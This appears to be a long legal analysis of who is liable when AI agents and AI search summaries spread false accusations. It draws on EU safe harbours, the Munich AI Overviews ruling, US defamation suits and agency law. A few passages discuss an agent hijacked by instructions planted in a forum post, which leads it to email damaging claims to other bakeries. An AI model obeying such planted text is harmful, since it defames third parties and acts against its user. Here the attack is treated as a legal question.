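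The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it does not help the mill itself. If the forum post had said that a court convicted the mill's owner, the owner could invoke the GDPR, although criminal convictions come under a different article from the sensitive data in *Russmedia*. The deployer would have trouble describing itself as a passive host in that case, because its agent chose the information, wrote the emails and picked the recipients. The deployer might do better to argue that the bakery owner, for whom the agent was working, was the controller, though a court could find that both were.

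A duty to check an agent's emails before sending would work better than a duty to delete them afterwards, since nobody can reliably recall an email. But a duty to check is hard to impose without some of the monitoring that safe harbours were supposed to make unnecessary.

In the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EU's data protection board (EDPB) does not rule out that a recommender system's choice of content could be an automated "decision" under the GDPR if it has serious consequences for someone. An AI agent dropping a self-employed supplier because of a forum post looks more like a decision than a recommender system choosing which video to show next.

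### Conduit, cache, host or search tool

A deployer could still try to bring parts of its agent's work under one of the protected functions. An agent that forwards a message unchanged to an address the user has typed comes close to being a conduit. The bakery's agent doesn't if it wrote the emails itself and chose the recipients. Both section 512 and the DSA require that a conduit neither select nor modify the content.

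The case is less clear when the instructions were planted. Under Section 512, a conduit may choose recipients as an automatic response to another person's request, and the attacker did request those emails. If the agent copied the attacker's text word for word, its deployer could reasonably argue that it had only transmitted the text. Section 512 would help only with a copyright claim, but, as under Section 230, the hijacked agent may be easier to defend.

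The caching safe harbour could cover an unaltered copy of a page that the deployer keeps to serve later requests for that page. It would not cover a summary, and it probably would not cover a copy kept for the model to reason from, because that copy has a different purpose. Where the protection applies, it places little burden on the deployer. Under section 512, the deployer need not act on a complaint about the cached copy until the original has been taken down or a court has ordered its removal.

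Files that a user uploads for the agent to work on are the most likely to qualify for the hosting safe harbour. Notes that the agent writes for itself are less likely to qualify. If the user switched on the memory feature, the deployer can argue that the notes are stored at the user's direction. But the DSA also requires the user to have provided the information, and the accusation in the agent's notes came from a stranger on a forum.

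Section 512 protects search tools when they refer or link users to infringing material. If an agent produces a summary with a link underneath, Section 512 may protect the link but not the copied or rewritten text above it.

Selecting and altering content therefore puts a deployer's protection at greater risk here than under Section 230. The rules for hosting are slightly less strict than those for conduits or caching, since neither law expressly forbids a host to alter anything. But the hosting protection covers only the storage of users' material. Under the DSA's recitals, which explain its purpose, a company is not protected if its active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or if the information comes from the company itself.

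### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, but it did not decide who is liable for what ChatGPT writes (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks from illegal content and risks to elections.

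The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, by Pinsent Masons, quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" and qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

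Commentators had disagreed about this beforehand. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, wanted to separate tools that merely assist a search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even when the answers draw on a search. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because users can build custom applications on it.

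The designation leaves it unclear whether much of the product is covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of ChatGPT search users in the EU at 159.1 million and note that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They think OpenAI may still have to assess that function's risks as a "related system". Commenting on the press release, Tobias Mast of the research institute Leibniz-HBI noted that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. He thinks the DSA is a good fit in principle but was designed for services that distribute other people's content.

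Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given it a safe harbour and implied that its output is third-party material. The first point is overstated, because a service labelled a platform must still meet the conditions in Article 6 of the DSA for each piece of content. The second is a fair concern, because a platform under the DSA is a kind of host, and a host stores what its users provide.

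ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not give OpenAI a safe harbour or the flour mill a way to complain. Article 16 applies to hosts, so the designation alone does not bring a false answer based on a web search under it. The duty to reduce systemic risks concerns harm across society and does not provide for a decision on an individual complaint like the mill's. The mill would have to rely on national law and argue that the answer was OpenAI's own statement, which was the issue in a Munich judgment on AI summaries.

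## When an AI summary counts as the company's own statement

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear alongside ordinary search results and link to some of them. In May 2026 a Munich court held that two of these answers were Google's own statements, so Google could not defend them as other people's content. An AI agent's report to its user is much the same kind of text. The ruling relies on a distinction that German courts drew long before generative AI.

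### Direct and indirect interferers

German law lets a person or company obtain an order against an "interferer" (*Störer*) who violates their rights, even if the interferer is not at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm through their own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes, despite having the legal power to prevent it. If the flour mill sued over the forum post in Germany, the post's author would be a direct interferer and the forum's operator would normally be an indirect one.

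A direct interferer is liable from the start, while an indirect interferer is liable only after neglecting a duty to check, which for online services usually begins with a complaint. A company that displays someone else's words can become a direct interferer by adopting them as its own. Courts ask whether a reasonable average user, looking at the whole presentation, would think the company had taken responsibility for the content, and they are supposed to be cautious about finding that it had.

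The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has applied these ideas to search engines twice. A 2013 case concerned autocomplete, which suggests words to add to a search. The court regarded the suggestions as the operator's own because the operator's software had linked the words based on users' searches. But the operator generally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

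The 2018 case concerned ordinary search results. The court reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page first would threaten the search engines' existence. Operators also have no dealings with the people who write the pages, so they can't easily investigate the content. An operator therefore had to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first glance.

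Google based its Munich defence on both rulings, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The 2013 ruling was arguably more useful to Google because the operator's own software had produced the words in that case, yet the operator had no duty to act until it knew of a problem.

### Two false overviews and a complaint

Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) arose from searches for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a publishing group with 12 imprints. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the shop's name. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an overview beginning "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". The overview accused the group and one of its subsidiaries of demanding money from customers who had already paid and of changing names to avoid identification, and it linked them to unrelated companies.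 A second overview, on 26 January, added that the group sent bills after telephone calls that never took place.

Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about a different business. The article did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. On 10 February the search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews eventually changed, and later versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

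On 28 May the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had asked for an interim order rather than compensation, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless.

### The three grounds

The first ground was that Google's system had used its own wording and structure. The overviews opened by answering "Yes", grouped the accusations under headings such as typical scams, and closed with advice on what readers should do. None of the cited pages presented the material this way. Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court held Google responsible for the result.

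The court gave more weight to its second ground, that the overviews contained claims that did not appear in any source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing names.

The third ground was that the publishers had no other way to get a remedy. They could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made these claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, it could ignore any accusation that took some work to disprove, and the victim would have nobody to sue.

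The court also said the two earlier rulings did not help Google, because an overview answers a question rather than suggesting one as autocomplete does, and because an overview is a convenience when links already make the internet usable. The second reason may not last, since people who get used to generated answers may stop opening links. The court's better argument was that Google can compare its own summary with the pages it cites, whereas a search operator can't tell whether a stranger's page is true. The court therefore treated Google as a direct interferer and refused it the hosting protection in the Digital Services Act.

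### Links that users could have checked

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered with a rule from German press law. A headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside would correct it, because many people read only the front page. The overviews also made sense by themselves and contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

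A prominent warning might have helped Google with the first part of that answer, but not with the second. An agent's deployer would find this argument harder to make than Google did, because people use agents to avoid reading the pages themselves, and an agent may act before they can read them. The two bakeries that received the email about the mill may not have had a link to follow.

### How much a complaint matters

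The judges left open whether a narrower rule might apply, under which a company must check its summary only after someone points out a possible violation. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained both by email and through Google's form. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare the overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

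The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the ruling may affect search companies more than the finding that the statements were Google's. That seems right. If later courts adopt the narrower rule, Google will again be able to wait for a complaint, as an indirect interferer can. But it would then have to investigate properly, and could no longer dismiss a complaint on the ground that the violation wasn't obvious at first glance.

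Google also argued that the case had become pointless because its system had stopped producing the disputed text. The court did not accept this as a lasting correction, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and the algorithms might produce the same claims again.

### What the publishers lost, and the appeal

Two of the publishers' claims failed. One overview had said they worked with a particular debt collection company. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), this statement was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, so the publishers had to prove it false, and they did not. They also wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained that claim. Readers might have inferred it, but German law does not hold a speaker liable for every conclusion readers could draw.

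The challenge to the accusation of "dubious business practices" could also have failed, because the court classed the accusation as an opinion, and German law protects even unreasonable opinions. Google lost on this point mainly because the opinion depended on the invented connection with other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm produced the opinion and no person held it. This last reason would apply to almost any agent that rates a business or recommends against it.

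Google said on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general. The ruling is an interim order, and German procedure does not allow disputes over such orders to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so an authoritative answer will have to come from another case.

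### Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Berlin

That other case may be one from Hamm. A chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website told a visitor that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), neither doctor held that title. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such claims.

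The clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own material, which contained no such error. The court held the clinic responsible anyway because it used the chatbot to talk to customers. After the complaint, the clinic quickly switched the chatbot off and had it reprogrammed with a filter, which the court treated as evidence that the clinic had controlled it all along. In AI agent terms, the clinic was a deployer, and it could not shift responsibility to the firm that built the system. The judgment was not final as of June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

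Two earlier rulings date from September 2025. In Frankfurt, a surgeon sued Google over an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, the court accepted that a false overview could in principle unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because it found that this one was not false. In Hamburg, a court applied personality rights, the German protection for reputation, to a statement that a chatbot had made up. Vetrugno argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that these rulings and the Munich one are converging, even though the courts relied on different laws.

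Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, according to Grünecker, because users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The Munich judges had also considered how users see a summary, but reached the opposite conclusion. The two rulings can coexist because the Berlin case concerned advertising and trademarks, while the Munich case concerned accusations of fraud. Still, the Berlin ruling makes it hard to call the German position settled.

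In the Munich, Hamburg and Hamm cases, the AI system had made up at least part of its output, so none of them directly tests whether a company is liable when its system accurately repeats a lie.

### Wolf River Electric

The closest American case also concerns a claim that an AI allegedly made up. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* reports that the company's executives tried to fix the problem with Google's tools, without success. The company sued Google for defamation in March 2025.

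The complaint alleges that Google cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation. It also identifies a customer who pulled out of a $150,000 contract after reading about the supposed lawsuit, even though Wolf River's chief executive had told the customer the story was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier AI libel suits, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million.

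Google tried to move the case to federal court in June 2025. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, which left liability to the Minnesota state court. If the company suing Google can prove that no source made the accusation, Google will have trouble claiming Section 230 immunity.

In a newer Illinois case, James Keene, whose life story became a television series, alleges that Google described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". His complaint says that the Wikipedia article did not say this. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Another defamation suit against Google, Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), survived a motion to dismiss in July. If Keene is right, a citation can make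 matters worse by giving a made-up claim the authority of a source that never made it. A deployer that wants to blame a source will have to show what the source said.

### An agent that repeats a lie accurately

The flour mill's problem is different because the agent accurately repeated the forum post's claim that a court had convicted the mill of fraud.

The second Munich ground therefore no longer applies. The third is weaker, because the mill can sue the post's author and complain to the forum. It still has some force, since the author may be impossible to trace and removing the post would not correct the emails. The first ground still applies if the agent wrote its own report, stated the conviction as a fact and advised the bakery owner to find another supplier, but it would hardly apply if the agent had only quoted the post and named the forum.

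The court's argument about checking is also weaker here. Google could have found its error by comparing its overview with the cited article, which was about someone else. The deployer would not find the error by comparing the agent's report with the forum post, because the two match. It would have to look at court records or ask the mill, which is the kind of outside investigation that the Federal Court of Justice did not expect of search engines in 2018. A deployer does have some easier options that a list of links does not offer. Its agent could look for a second source before calling a business a convicted fraudster, or could write that the accusation comes from an anonymous post and that nothing else confirms it.

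The part of the Munich judgment on proof helps the mill more than the three main grounds do. Google had shown the court critical customer reviews to support some of the accusations, including the claims that the publishers ignored letters and failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. Because these claims damaged the publishers' reputation, LG München I required Google to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. The court noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims. Google had also adopted the claims by rewording them. On that reasoning, the deployer would have to produce evidence of the mill's conviction, and no such evidence exists.

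The passage is short, however, and not a clear precedent for summaries that accurately repeat their sources. The court said only that the accusations might have come from reviews, and it had already said that one of these accusations, the claim about changing names, was missing from the pages Google linked to.

The Munich court asked who an ordinary reader would think was making the statement. A Google user sees an answer from Google, but the two bakeries saw an email from another bakery owner. Under the same test, the email might count as a statement by that owner, who never asked for it, rather than by the deployer.

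### The older rule on repeating a libel

Under a much older rule in English and American law, someone who accurately repeats a libel is generally liable as if they had made the accusation themselves. A newspaper that prints "a neighbour says the mill committed fraud" must defend the accusation of fraud, not just prove that the neighbour said it. Without this rule, anyone could safely spread a lie by naming the person it came from. Repetition also does its own harm by bringing the lie to new readers and often making it more believable. Few people may have read the forum post, but the bakery owner paid attention to the same accusation in a business report.

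Under this rule the mill would not need any of the three Munich grounds. The agent's choice of words would make little difference, and the mill could sue the deployer even if it could also sue the author. German law also covers repetition to some extent, since the Munich order forbids Google from asserting or disseminating the claims. In the United States, Section 230 largely displaces the rule for online services when another provider supplied the words, so the difference between a quotation and a paraphrase matters much more there.

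The rule developed around people and newspapers, who choose what to repeat and can leave an accusation out. The law was less strict with distributors such as booksellers, the category in which Zeran had tried to place AOL. A deployer whose agent passes on a page unchanged can reasonably compare itself to a bookseller. The comparison is much less convincing when the agent has written its own report and told the bakery owner to stop buying from the mill.

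## Liability that depends on what the company knew

Zeran tried to use the distributor rule against AOL. Under that rule, a bookseller is liable for a libellous book only if the bookseller knows, or has good reason to know, of the libel and keeps selling the book. If courts applied the rule to a deployer, it would owe the flour mill nothing for the false accusation until it knew, or had good reason to know, of the libel. But when an agent has read the forum post and no employee has, it is hard to say whether the deployer knows about it.

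### Five grades of knowledge

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) defined three grades of knowledge in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between computer programs. Actual knowledge means that the person did know the fact, although a court may infer this from what anyone in that position would have realised. Wilful blindness means shutting one's eyes to the obvious, which the court treated as actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge means that a reasonable person in the same position would have known, so the law treats the defendant as having known.

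A company has red-flag knowledge, a term from American copyright law, when it is aware of facts that would make the wrong obvious to a reasonable person. It can have constructive knowledge without being aware even of those facts. In American libel law, recklessness means publishing a statement despite serious doubts about its truth.

| Grade | What the mill might prove about a manager at the deployer | One place where the law uses it |
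|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Knew that no court had convicted the mill | Duty to remove a known libel from one's property |
| Wilful blindness | Suspected the story was false and told staff not to look into it | Counts as actual knowledge in Singapore contract law |
| Red-flag knowledge | Had read a complaint with an official record attached | Hosting safe harbour in section 512 |
| Recklessness | Seriously doubted the story but let the agent repeat it | Libel claims by public figures in the United States |
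| Constructive knowledge | Had never heard the story, but a careful manager would have | Some claims to undo a mistaken contract in Singapore |

### Libels on a shelf or a wall

A bookseller has no duty to read the stock, so "reason to know" is closer to red-flag knowledge than to constructive knowledge. A similar rule covers people who merely own the place where a libel appears. Under section 577 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an owner who "intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove" defamatory matter that he knows is on display on his property is liable for its continued publication (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). The usual example is graffiti on a bar wall. In *Scott v. Hull* (1970), an Ohio court pointed out that owners in earlier cases had done more than fail to act, because they kept inviting the public in after learning of the libel.

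Both rules are likely to survive in some form. In 2026, members of the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a new draft on defamation. The contents list in the institute's *Torts* (2026) includes a section on distributors and another on failing to remove someone else's content from one's property.

Lawyers disagree about whether a publisher must also take down its own online article after learning that it is false. Eugene Volokh argues that courts could develop such a duty from section 577. He writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that the duty would begin only when the subject of the article complains and would not require anyone to publish a retraction. Abrazado (2025), however, argues in *You Can't Unring the Bell* that mass media have no duty in negligence to remove a defamatory statement.

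Section 577 would help the mill little, because the two emails are in other people's mailboxes and the note in the agent's saved memory is not displayed to anyone. If the agent used that note to email a third bakery after the mill had complained, the mill could sue over the new email without needing a rule about failing to remove old material. In an American court, the deployer would also raise Section 230 as a defense, which *Zeran* extended to distributors who had received a complaint.

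### Twitter v. Taamneh

The mill might instead argue that the deployer helped the post's author spread the lie. The US Supreme Court made that kind of claim difficult in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. Relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting ISIS. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their services, failed to remove enough of its accounts, and recommended its posts through their algorithms.

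The relatives lost because aiding and abetting requires a defendant to take part in a wrong consciously and culpably, so as to help it succeed. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's view that matching ISIS posts with interested users was still "passive assistance". The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) described the case as mostly about "passive nonfeasance", or failure to act, for which a claimant needs especially strong evidence of assistance and guilty knowledge. The companies had dealt with ISIS at arm's length, as they did with most users, and their connection with the attack was remote.

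### The billion-dollar verdict against Cox

Copyright owners had an easier test to meet until 25 March 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal copying to particular connections, and it sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices over roughly two years.

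Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and a subscriber risked losing all service after 13 notices. But it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its system had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages reassessed but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

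The Supreme Court reversed that finding. It held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing companies in the 2005 *Grokster* case did when they promoted their software for infringing uses. The owner can also prove it by showing that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no commercially significant lawful use. Sony avoided liability under this second test in 1984, when the Court found that people could lawfully use its Betamax recorder to tape a programme and watch it later.

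Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads this as an apparent rejection of the older test, which required only knowledge and a material contribution. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She warned that internet providers no longer have a reason to meet the conditions of the copyright safe harbour. She would have ruled for Cox under aiding-and-abetting law, because the notices identified an internet connection but not the person using it.

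### When the company's own agent does the act

In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann imagines *Cox* coming up in disputes about "errant AI actors", since nobody intentionally designs them to stray. A deployer could cite *Cox* if a customer used a general-purpose agent to run a piracy business, but the case would be much less useful against the mill.

*Cox* is about liability for a wrong that someone else commits. Cox supplied an internet connection, and its subscribers did the copying. When the agent cancels the mill's order, it is hard to identify anyone other than the deployer who committed the wrong. The post's author lied but did not cancel the order, the bakery owner asked only for a review, and the agent is not a legal person. The mill would argue that the deployer itself cancelled the order, and a rule about helping someone else commit a wrong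 does not answer that claim.

The facts differ too. Cox could not directly control how people used its connections or tell one user in a household from another, whereas a deployer chooses its agent's tools and can record every step. *Cox* also interprets copyright law, so courts applying other areas of law may borrow its reasoning but don't have to.

*Cox* and *Taamneh* would help the deployer most with the emails in the second version of the mill's case, where the post contains planted instructions, because the attacker is an obvious wrongdoer whom the deployer did not want to help. The mill could still sue the deployer for its own carelessness in failing to guard against the attack, and would not have to prove that the deployer intended to help the attacker.

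### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist named Riehl. Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before and found within 90 minutes that it had done so again. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

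The court gave three independent reasons. A reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not proved negligence or anything worse. He also admitted that the answer had done him no harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that Walters could not get punitive damages because Georgia law requires a claimant to ask for a correction first, which he had not done.

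Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes invent facts. The court answered that this standard would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care would protect a developer. So a company that knows its model makes mistakes does not necessarily know that a particular statement is false.

The case is a weak precedent because Walters brought so little evidence. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to prevent errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, also points out that judging care by industry practice is a problem because a company of OpenAI's size largely sets that practice itself.

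The mill would be in a much better position than Walters. It has lost a large order, and the two bakeries had no reason to distrust an email from another bakery. The bakeries would not have seen any warning the deployer shows its users.

### What repeated warnings did for Starbuck

Unlike Walters, the filmmaker and activist Robert Starbuck had complained many times before he sued. According to his complaint, he found in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department. He is suing over 22 later statements, the earliest from 14 August, including false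 claims that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man in the leg.

Both sides accepted for the time being that Starbuck is a public figure. He must therefore prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. Because Google is a company, he must prove this about the individuals responsible for the publication. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his case.

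The posts on X carried limited weight. They concerned an earlier product, Bard, and statements that are not part of the lawsuit. Judge Adams did not decide whether they were strong evidence. But Google had since combined Bard with the newer Gemini, so the two might share a defect, and no binding authority required the judge to ignore the posts.

The letters mattered more because Google received both before its AI produced any of the 22 statements. Neither side had shown the letters to the court, but the judge reasoned that they might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, who might then have done nothing though they could have acted. Google objected that its lawyers were not those people. The judge was not persuaded, since managing an AI product is "certainly a team effort" and hardly any case law applies this rule to AI.

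Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's statement that Google had deliberately built it to damage the political opponents of Google executives. The judge allowed this for now but called the theory sensational. The chatbot's statement seems much weaker evidence than the letters, because a chatbot that makes false accusations of crimes could presumably also give a false account of why it was built.

The court decided only that the case may proceed. At this stage, a Delaware complaint only has to describe something possible, but at trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. For this motion only, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and the court took no position on that.

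If the case reaches trial, the wording of the letters could be decisive. A bookseller who receives a complaint knows which book it concerns. But suppose Starbuck complained in his letters about an invented assault, and the AI later invented a shooting. Google would have known that its AI was unreliable about Starbuck, but not that this new claim existed. That is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. The mill's complaint would be simpler, because the mill would be denying one specific claim that anyone could check. As a private business, it would also probably not have to prove actual malice in an American court.

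### Employees, complaint records or the agent's context

A forum operator can truthfully say that none of its employees read a post. The deployer of an AI agent can say the same even when its agent read the whole post and used it. To decide what the deployer knew, a court could look at what its employees knew, its records of complaints, or the agent's context, which is all the text the model had when it acted.

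American libel law looks to what employees knew, as *Starbuck* shows. Judges are used to this approach and can test employees' knowledge with testimony and internal messages. Under it, the deployer knew nothing when its agent sent the emails, and might still know nothing after a complaint if software handles complaints too. Wilful blindness would cover a manager who suspected a problem and avoided checking, but not a company where no one suspected anything.

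Complaint records are easier to work with. The company would be treated as knowing a complaint's contents from the day it arrives, much as a host is under a takedown system. The mill could prove the date, and the deployer would have a fair chance to investigate. But this approach wouldn't cover the cancelled order or the two emails, which came before any complaint. A complaint may also never reach the deployer's staff. If one of the bakeries forwards the email to the mill, the mill will probably reply to the sender, which is the bakery owner's account, and the agent may read the reply and file it away.

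Treating the deployer as knowing whatever is in its agent's context would establish its knowledge at the moment of the harm, and a good log would prove it. This rule would sometimes attribute too much knowledge to the deployer. A model can overlook a sentence in a long prompt, and the text of a successful injection is always in the context, so the deployer would be treated as knowing about every injection that worked on its agent.

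The context would also be of limited help to the mill. It would show that the agent had read a stranger's accusation of fraud, but not that the agent knew the accusation was false, because it had read nothing that contradicted the post. The result would change if the agent had also opened an official record showing no conviction and had cancelled the order anyway. A sensible compromise would be to treat the context like red-flag knowledge, so that the deployer is responsible only for what a reasonable person would have realised after reading the same text.

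### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

The Singapore court had to decide what a company knew about trades that no human saw as they happened. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that offered to sell ether for about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, whenever the exchange had too few other orders. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several systems. The exchange ran short of orders, and its platform automatically bought ether for two other customers at B2C2's price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it, or should have known.

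The majority looked at what the programmer, Mr Boonen, knew, because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It would have been enough if he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept that price, and had set it to profit from such mistakes. He did not have to foresee the exact failure. The court would also have counted anything that he, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trades. But Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

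The approach suits language models badly because nobody wrote code telling the agent to drop a supplier accused of fraud. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop for AI that might "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the same doctrine for systems that run without human involvement and whose output is not fixed in advance.

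If a court did apply the majority's test, the mill would probably fail. Developers know that planted text can mislead agents, and the majority accepted that knowing about a type of mistake can be enough. But it also required an intention to exploit the mistake, and the deployer gains nothing from the mill's loss. The majority's comments on later knowledge help the mill more. A deployer that receives the complaint and leaves the false note in the agent's memory is much like someone who discovers a mistake and lets the program keep trading.

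Jonathan Mance dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if told what had happened. B2C2 had given its own answer the next morning, in an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". A court can apply this test without deciding what a computer knows. In the mill's case, it could ask whether a reasonable buyer who had read the same pages as the agent would have believed the conviction was real. Based on one forum post, the answer is probably no. But Mance wanted to undo a windfall, and nobody suggested at that point that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else. In a claim for compensation, his test would be hard to distinguish from negligence.

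### Treating the agent's knowledge as its principal's

Agency law offers another way to treat the company as knowing what its agent read. A principal, the person for whom an agent acts, is generally treated as knowing what the agent knows about matters within the agent's job. If a purchasing clerk learns that the mill has no conviction, the clerk's employer can't plead ignorance, even if the clerk never mentioned it. Without this rule, a business could avoid knowing inconvenient facts by delegating the work.

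The obvious objection is that an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the standard American definition, which requires both sides to consent to the relationship, and software can't consent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents do not qualify, although it suggests that the case for applying agency law might strengthen as systems become more autonomous. A court could still borrow the rule about knowledge without accepting the rest of agency law, because the worry about delegation applies to software too.

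The rule is also limited to what falls within the agent's job, and the deployer would argue that emailing other bakeries was never part of a supplier review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists acting outside the limits of authority among the usual arguments of principals who want to escape liability. Agency law also makes an exception for an agent who works against the principal, which fairly describes an agent under an attacker's control.

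In practice, the rule may also attribute knowledge to the wrong principal. The agent was working for the bakery owner, so the owner, not the deployer, would most naturally count as knowing whatever the agent read. An agent may open hundreds of pages for a single task, and few users will look at any of them. The owner could therefore lose the defence of not having known while the deployer kept it, even though the deployer built the agent and could have logged every page.

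## Who is treated as having acted when an agent acts

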